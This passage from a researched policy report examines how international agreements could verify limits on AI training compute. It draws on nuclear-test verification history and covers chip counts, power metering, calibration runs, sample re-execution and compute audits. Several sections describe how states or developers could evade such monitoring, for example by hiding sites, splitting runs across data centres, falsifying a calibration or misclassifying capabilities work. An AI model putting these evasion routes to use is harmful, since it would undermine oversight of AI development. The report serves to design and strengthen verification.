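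The governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which needed none because it did not ban underground tests.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

Decoupling is also central to a current dispute. DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*, told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. He said China had also prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons", but he gave no yield for the June 2020 test. China has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and its last acknowledged test was in 1996.

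The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, replied the same day that its network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 720 km away. Liang gives the time of the event as 9:18 GMT. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

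In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the data alone could not show what had caused them. The coordinates he gave are about 60 km apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, points out that both are more than 100 km from the test site at Lop Nur. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, cautioned that nobody could fix the location precisely with so little data, so the distance is weaker evidence against a test there than it looks.

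NORSAR found the same signal in its own analysis. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern because they push outward on all the surrounding rock, whereas earthquakes happen when two blocks of rock slide past each other. But some earthquakes look similar, particularly in the records of a single station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

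The signal was much weaker than those from earlier Chinese tests. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), an earthquake safety group in California, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. At magnitude 2.75, the ground motion would have been about 140 times weaker than in the smallest of those tests.

NORSAR estimates a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes if the event was an explosion in close contact with rock, according to JIIA. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that a magnitude of 2.75 might mean tens of tons. Such figures can easily differ. The magnitude-yield lines for Semipalatinsk and Nevada quoted by Khalturin and colleagues give about 5 and 36 tons, although seismologists drew them for much larger explosions.

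Decoupling would make the true yield larger. The table multiplies both ends of NORSAR's range by the published reductions.

| Place of explosion | Reduction in signal | Yield if it looked like 3 tonnes | Yield if it looked like 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close contact with rock | None | 3 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 30 tonnes | 75 to 150 tonnes |
| Rounded cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 120 tonnes | 300 to 600 tonnes |
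| Cavity in a salt dome | 70 times | 210 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

So the yield could be anywhere from 3 tonnes to about a kiloton, if there was an explosion at all. Knowing the type of rock would narrow this range, but accounts of the site differ. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite and other rock, where cavities muffle explosions less than in salt.

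Other public evidence has not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But they acknowledge that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible signs.

Kitov reprocessed the monitoring network's data for 21 to 23 June by comparing the recordings with the waveforms of 76 earlier events in the region. This method can reveal signals about ten times weaker than those found by standard processing, which looks for any sudden increase in ground motion. It produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, though analysts had not yet checked any of the 30 by hand. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. Kitov does not discuss the signal at 9:18, but the results show that small events are common in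 this part of China. A signal that looks like an explosion of a few tonnes could therefore have an industrial cause, and seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosive was nuclear.

The US government may have other evidence. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the full case is. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February. The ministry accused Washington of making up excuses to resume its own tests, according to *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

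A test of a few hundred tons would be militarily useful. Liang summarises the National Academies' assessment that tests below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, while tests between 100 tons and 1 kt can help a state improve its implosion designs. The network's 500-tonne limit is roughly 1/300 of the old 150 kt threshold, but even though the treaty bans all tests, a state could still carry out useful ones below that limit.

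The treaty allows on-site inspections to resolve such disputes, but only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. The United States has raised the issue with China in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). By October it was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

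American scientists are also trying to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives underground to learn more about the signals from low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test.

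### Data centres missing from the map

A developer cannot muffle a data centre the way a state can muffle a nuclear test, because the heat from the chips has to be released, but it can use a site that outsiders have not found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

Epoch AI gets this percentage by comparing the capacity of the sites it lists with the total in its records of chip sales. The comparison shows roughly how much capacity is missing from the map, but not where it is. If the missing sites use as much power per unit of computing as the listed ones, they have about 18 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, on top of the 15.1 GW in the database. The 90% range corresponds to 4 to 35 GW.

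Most of this capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and prioritises the largest. It also knows the United States best, where local governments often publish building and air quality permits. Other countries may publish little. In China a building often covers the substation, hiding one of the three features Epoch AI uses to recognise a data centre from above.

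Large sites are easier to find partly because a campus that needs hundreds of megawatts (MW) is likely to appear in news reports, permit applications and utilities' plans. Many sites below 100 MW never attract this attention, and Epoch AI says that together they could hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

Such sites are small by the AI industry's standards, but they could still support large training runs. A 100 MW site with the same computing capacity per megawatt as Google's Omaha data centre would have about 84,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, five times California's threshold. A government with its own satellites and intelligence sources would presumably find more of these sites than Epoch AI, but how many more is unknown.

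Sales records that name the buyer can help find undeclared sites. If a company has bought far more chips than its known buildings could hold, the rest must be in storage, in rented space or at a site that analysts have missed. This works only for large discrepancies. At Omaha's ratio, the world's AI capacity would be about 28 million H100e, and a site needs only about 16,000 H100e to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. To detect that site by subtraction, an analyst would have to know both the world total and the combined capacity of all other sites to within about 0.06%. Transfers of chips after the first sale add further uncertainty.

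### Runs split between sites

Developers can also divide one training run among several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether this would work for a run as large as 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Its scenario has 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The sites would draw 10 GW in total, and 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre would connect them.

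The sites would divide each batch of text and combine their results, as chips do within one building. But signals take time to travel between sites, so the chips may have to wait for them.

Epoch AI calculated that wait for a model with 72 trillion parameters. Training would take about 1.8 million updates, so a 100-day run would allow 4.8 seconds for each. The wait would be about 220 milliseconds per update. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of fibre, and sending the results would take most of the rest. Even if the chips sat idle during the wait, the run would take only about 5% longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

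Developers already split training runs on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

When a run is split across sites, an outside observer can't infer its size from the size of one site. The average site in Epoch AI's example would draw about 435 MW and do 1/23 of the work. An analyst who watched one site and assumed the whole run was there would estimate about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 23 times too low. Even an analyst who found all 23 sites could not tell from power use alone whether they shared one run, because 23 separate runs could use the same amount.

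Splitting a run across sites also weakens the most reliable inference an outsider can make from capacity, which is an upper limit on the size of a run. A site with 1,000 H100e cannot complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but it can contribute to one. The upper limit then has to include every site that might be connected to that one, even those the observer has not found.

The connections between sites may leave evidence. Epoch AI's network needs a link between neighbouring sites with about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, and builders would have to lay it along highways and get permits in several states. The sites would also have to work in step, so their power use might rise and fall together, and verifiers could use fast meters at two sites to look for a shared rhythm. But the five-second cycle in this example is slower than the range that Kimpson and colleagues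 searched for signs of training, so their method would have to rely on faster components of the rhythm.

Reinforcement learning needs less coordination between sites. A site that only generates rollouts looks from outside like one running inference, and it can send the rollouts elsewhere for training without exchanging results after every update.

Estimates from the finished model have errors, but they avoid the problem of undeclared sites and split runs because the model's size and abilities do not depend on where the developer trained it.

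### How small a site should count?

Researchers disagree about how small a data centre an AI agreement should monitor. Baker and colleagues focus on large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips for several months. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests a practical reason for a limit of that order, since cooling for 10,000 H100e is conspicuous and cooling for 1,000 is much less so. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, sets a much lower limit and would monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100e, the equivalent of two standard Nvidia servers.

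Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the agreement should prevent. The next table shows the computing capacity needed to reach three possible limits in 90 days at 40% utilisation, either at one site or at each of ten equal sites.

| Limit on training compute | One site | Each of ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 H100e | 1,600 H100e |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 H100e | 160 H100e |
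| 10^24 FLOP | 160 H100e | 16 H100e |

The Institute's draft sets a low threshold for sites because it would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and because the Institute is concerned about split runs. An agreement with a limit of 10^26 FLOP could exempt much larger sites. Any fixed threshold may also become too high as algorithms improve. At the average rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later, in the same time, with about a sixth of the chips.

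A very low threshold would cover clusters of a few dozen chips, which universities, hospitals and ordinary companies own. Inspectors would have to deal with far more sites, nearly all of them irrelevant to the agreement. Satellites could not find most of these sites, so monitoring would depend on records of who owns the chips.

Whether such a low threshold is necessary depends on how well training works across many small sites. Epoch AI's study offers limited evidence on this, because all 23 of its sites are large enough to show up in satellite images. It also assumes that dedicated fibre connects the sites. Epoch AI calculates that, over an ordinary business internet connection, sites could exchange results in under a second only for a model of up to about 560 million parameters, which is far smaller than a leading model. Researchers are developing training methods that exchange results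 less often, which would ease this restriction.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus whenever they can get enough power, because a split run is harder to manage and has more points of failure. A state trying to hide a run might split it anyway and accept the extra work and delay, just as a nuclear tester might accept the expense of digging a cavity.

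## What an agreement could add: declarations, calibration and access

A developer's own records show which sites a training run used and how much of each, and an agreement could require the developer to declare both. Inspectors would then check a declared number instead of having to estimate it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing used for training among the claims that verification could cover.

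Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check both that AI chips are used as declared and that there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre makes the same distinction. A limit on training compute needs both checks, because a developer could declare one run honestly and hide another.

### Declarations and chip counts

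A declaration could name the sites, the chips, the start and end dates, the number format, and the number of model parameters and training tokens. These details are enough to calculate the run's FLOP in two ways, from the hardware and from the model. They also reveal the size of the model and of its training data, which leading developers often keep secret. States could start exchanging declarations as soon as they agreed on what counts toward a run's total. Without that agreement, a developer could shrink its declared figure by leaving out some of the computation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what to count.

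Inspectors could also start counting chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and one training run can be split across many small sites. A count reveals how much computing capacity a country has and where it is, but not its models or data.

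An accurate chip count also gives a firm upper limit on the size of a run, which inspectors can lower by subtracting the chip-hours they have verified were used for other work. In this method, called compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Google's Omaha data centre, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), has about 430 million H100e-hours available in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 35 million, or 8%. Inspectors would have to account for at least 92% of the available hours to rule out a hidden run of that size, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10^25 FLOP.

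Chips could also help verify their location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The method reveals only a rough position and needs no visits. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could answer from somewhere else. Existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before the method is used.

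### Sensors inside the fence

Inspectors could connect devices called network taps to the cables between chips. The traffic would show which chips are working on the same run and for how long. That would settle how much of a site the run uses, which is the largest source of error in outside estimates. But the same cables also carry information about the model, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the taps and the analysis to stay confidential. Some taps could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

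Power sensors expose less confidential information than closer monitoring would, but they also give inspectors less evidence. Baker and colleagues would use them mainly to check the total amount of declared work. Inspectors would calculate how much power that work should have taken and compare the result with the meter reading. A gap suggests undeclared work. The comparison requires a good model of how efficiently a given job can run on a given cluster, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

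*FLOP around and find out* reports a test of a related idea. Its estimator uses three signals from the chips: power draw, use of memory bandwidth, and traffic between chips. After calibration on sample training jobs covering 88 configurations, it estimated the FLOP of jobs not used in calibration with a median error of 10.4%. The author then altered the jobs to mislead the estimator, as a dishonest operator might. The median error rose to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. At that error, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be estimated at 5.9 × 10^25.

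### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a declared run more directly by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data it used between them. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of these records, so it cannot change them later. The inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether they get the same result. They also learn how many operations each interval took. Because each interval has to begin where the last one ended, the developer cannot simply leave some out.

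Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 1% of them. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

Repeating 300 intervals takes 3% of the original computation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would occupy about 490 H100e for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

Chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to pass such a check is an unsolved problem.

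The inspectors' computers need the model and its data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes keeping those computers in rooms with no outside connection, repeating each sample on several different machines, and wiping the memory afterwards. Its fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, but MIRI would switch to them only if they mature enough to be the better choice.

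*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of such a system, acknowledges that the system depends on trusted tracking of chips. Without that tracking, a government and its companies could build data centres that the inspectors didn't know about. The draft sets this problem aside as more political than technical.

### Chips that keep records, and people who talk

Security features inside the chips could record what each chip does. Baker and colleagues expect this approach to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a state would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips during manufacture. Insecure chips might also need replacing. A cheaper option is to add a secure processor beside each existing chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first published in November 2024, estimated that engineers could probably design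 and test one version in under two years.

Verification tools have not developed quickly enough to produce a working system. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a LessWrong user who claims no expertise, wrote on 1 December that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

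Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. An engineer who worked on a split run could tell inspectors which sites took part, which no outside sensor reveals. Whether anyone would come forward depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An interview could also expose far more than the size of a run, so Baker and colleagues want whistleblowers to report privately and only on a narrow range of subjects.

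Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: features in the chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. They expect that states could evade the technical layers until there is much more research, so an agreement signed now would rely mainly on chip counts, inspections and people.

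### A calibration run

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured an explosion at each country's test site, and the measurements helped correct the seismic estimates. The following version for compute is an illustration, not a published proposal.

The operator clears all other work from a building with 10,000 H100 chips. With the chips idle, a meter at the fence reads 5 MW. Inspectors then supply a program that trains a standard dense model with 70 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens of public text. They choose these sizes on the day, so the operator cannot prepare for them. The run takes

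6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^11) = 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Software can check this figure while the program runs. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n operations, and *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* used a tool that adds these up for every step of the program.

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the run lasts about seven hours. If the meter reads 17 MW throughout, the extra 12 MW adds up to 3.06 × 10^11 joules, or 3.03 picojoules per operation. During the run, the operator logs the utilisation and the temperature of the cooling water, and analysts photograph the coolers from orbit, so they also learn what a known load looks like from outside.

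The developer later trains its own model in the building, and the meter averages 14 MW for 60 days. Inspectors subtract the idle 5 MW, which leaves 9 MW, or 4.7 × 10^13 joules over the 60 days. Dividing by 3.03 picojoules per FLOP gives about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's upper threshold.

The table shows how much each kind of cooperation would reduce the error for an unfamiliar site. It starts from the total uncertainty factor of 5.4 estimated earlier. For the calibrated conversion from energy to FLOP, it assumes a factor of 1.3, which corresponds to the 10.4% median error in *FLOP around and find out* if the errors are lognormal. This assumption is optimistic because that paper's estimator used three signals from the chips, and a meter at the fence provides only one.

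| What the inspectors know | Factor of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Outside estimates only | 5.4 |
| Number and type of chips | 4.7 |
| Also a calibration run, and when the developer's run began and ended | 3.9 |
| Also the share of the site that the run used | 1.3 |

Calibration helps less with training runs than it did with nuclear explosions. This is because it corrected the seismologists' largest error, but it does not show what share of a site a training run uses. Inspectors would need verified declarations or network taps to determine that share.

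Other errors would remain. The developer's own program may need more or less energy per operation than the inspectors' program, especially if it uses 8-bit numbers. Inspectors could remove much of this error by calibrating on the developer's program, but that would expose the program to them. Reinforcement learning would need its own calibration because the chips also spend time generating text. New chips or better software would make the old calibration results obsolete.

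An operator could also cheat during calibration. If it secretly wasted power, the measured energy per operation would be too high, and inspectors would underestimate the size of every later run. A nuclear tester had no comparable way to change how well the rock carried seismic waves. Inspectors could guard against a false calibration by running the same program on their own chips. Kimpson found a similar weakness when monitoring a single chip, where a corrupted reference recording hid training without triggering a warning.

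### Auditing all of a company's compute

A company's own accounts could supply the missing share of the site. Dean and Larsen proposed regular compute reports in November 2026. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, which chips it used and for how many hours. For a research job, the log would also include the code and data. The company would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100e-hours, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify them.

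The declaration's main purpose is to show how much compute goes into making AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, research and development of new capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute, serving customers 19%, safeguards 4%, other research 4% and idle chips 7%. The remaining 2% is work for customers that the company later trains on. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute was misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

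Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. The 6% figure is their estimate, not the result of a trial, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

The 6% holds only if the accounts include all the company's computing and the auditor classifies it correctly. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that use computers outside the accounts or label capabilities work as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying. The auditor also has to convert hours on different chips to the common unit correctly, since an error there would change the shares even if every logged hour was correct.

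The estimate concerns how a company divides its compute, not the error in one run's FLOP. A large company could hide a lot of training within that 6%. If the 6% is a share of total compute, it would come to about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation for the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic is thought to have had at the end of 2025. That is over four times California's threshold. To size a particular run, the auditor would have to look at the individual jobs in the log, because the published totals combine the final run with experiments.

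### Assurance and secrecy

These methods work better when inspectors have more access, but more access also reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that this problem can reinforce itself. When a government limits access to protect its secrets, its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access, which exposes more secrets. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them extract unrelated information from the same records.

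Power meter readings can show that a site is training a model, but their rhythm also shows how long each update takes, which gives a rival a clue to the model's size or the efficiency of the developer's software.

Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China that would require both to declare any run above a certain size in advance and let it be monitored. These runs would still be legal. A joint body would compare records from the chips with the chip inventories, and request access if something looked wrong. The agreement would require less of both states than a ban, since its purpose is to prevent surprises. But verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and Daley warns that a state may refuse the agreement if it expects a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage.

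Lawfare is more optimistic about protecting secrets. It describes methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result is correct while revealing only that result. An inspector could learn that a run took fewer than 10^26 FLOP without seeing the model, the data or even the exact total. This answers much of Daley's objection for declared runs, but it helps less with undeclared ones, because a proof about the data a developer supplied cannot show that the data is complete. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips are, and some governments may consider that secret too.

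In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) draw on experience with nuclear weapons to warn against designing verification around the worst case. They say the main obstacles to good nuclear verification have been political. The American standard for verifying the 150 kt limit, which tightened from a factor of 2 to 1.3, supports that view. They also distinguish two nuclear models that writers on AI often mix. International inspectors check that civilian nuclear material inside a country stays civilian, while arms control treaties let states check each other's promises. Counting chips resembles the first model, and a FLOP limit between rivals is an example of the second.

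The pace of AI progress is another reason not to demand great precision. If the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 30% error in measuring a run is equivalent to less than two months of progress, and even a factor of 2 to about five months. Nobody knows the harmful level of compute that precisely, so reducing the error from a factor of 2 to 1.3 would make little practical difference to most agreements, while missing a run would matter much more.

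Researchers from China and Western countries have begun to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side can check. The researchers describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and look for ways to develop tools that both countries trust. Their paper does not commit either government, and they say practical arrangements still need research, testing and discussions with officials and companies.

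### Verifying inference only, or training as well

An agreement could ban all training for a time, so that inspectors would not have to measure the size of runs. They would only need to confirm that chips were running permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in this approach and says that AI 2040, a published policy plan, would start with it and add verified training later. Similarly, the Limited Test Ban Treaty did not require measuring the size of nuclear tests, as the 150 kt limit did.

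One way to enforce such a ban is to restrict how fast data can leave a group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. If the group writes 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, it needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. To take part in a larger training run by the usual method, it would have to send a correction for every parameter at every update. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per update, which would take almost six days to send at 0.4 megabytes a second.

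Giving a group of chips only a slow outside connection also limits the size of any secret run. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100e can perform at most 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, far below the EU's upper threshold. Inspectors would need to enter the building to install and monitor the connection, but would not need to see any code. Compression, or training methods that exchange results less often, would weaken the restriction. The connection would also be fast enough to carry text, so the group could generate rollouts and send them elsewhere for use in reinforcement learning.

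Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not reject it. Inference-only verification suits a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays below a FLOP limit is harder, but would let some training continue. If governments prepare only for a pause, they may be unable to verify a more moderate agreement, which they might find easier to accept. Starting with inference is still reasonable because the checks are simpler and both kinds of agreement need them. Even under a FLOP limit, inspectors have to confirm that chips declared as answering users' requests are not training.

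### Whether a FLOP limit stays useful

If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 within three years to stay equally strict. A developer could reach that lower limit in 90 days with about 80 H100e, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters as small as ten standard servers. The rate of improvement is very uncertain, but even at about 2.4-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the limit would have to fall about 14-fold in three years.

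Some advances also need little extra training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models scored as well as other models trained with ten times as much compute.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its Claude models from 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train made the problem more pressing. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let companies publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If capable models need much less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller clusters that inspectors don't watch could use the same algorithms. The disclosure may not cover Anthropic's largest models, so a limit could still restrain the most advanced runs even if it did not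 stop slightly older abilities from spreading.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure calculated from pre-training loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so a lower figure means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until researchers were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms, since they also lower perplexity.

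Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other measures. They list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: companies' figures are hard to compare, the measure is not tied to tests of specific dangers, it does not capture progress made after pre-training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Like Kaplan, they warn that developers could manipulate it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text poorly but could still be extremely capable. A perplexity limit would also depend on cooperation at least as much as a FLOP limit does, since inspectors could not check it on the finished model.

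Other proposals restrict how companies use AI to develop more AI. Dean and Larsen suggest allowing at most 15% of a company's compute to go to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Such a cap limits experiments as well as final runs, so a company could not avoid it by making its final run smaller.

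A "deployment lag" would instead make a company wait some months before using a new model for AI research, and a freeze would forbid it to use models above a certain ability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), LessWrong users elifland and romeo judge a cap on AI R&D compute to be about as good as these rules or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the approaches, because a cap takes effect at once and a lag has more benefits in the long term. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that restrictions begin only when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources to other uses, such as spreading existing AI through the economy.

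Inspectors would still need accounts of companies' computing under nearly all of these rules. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could promise not to use its newest model for research, and then use it on computers that nobody monitors.
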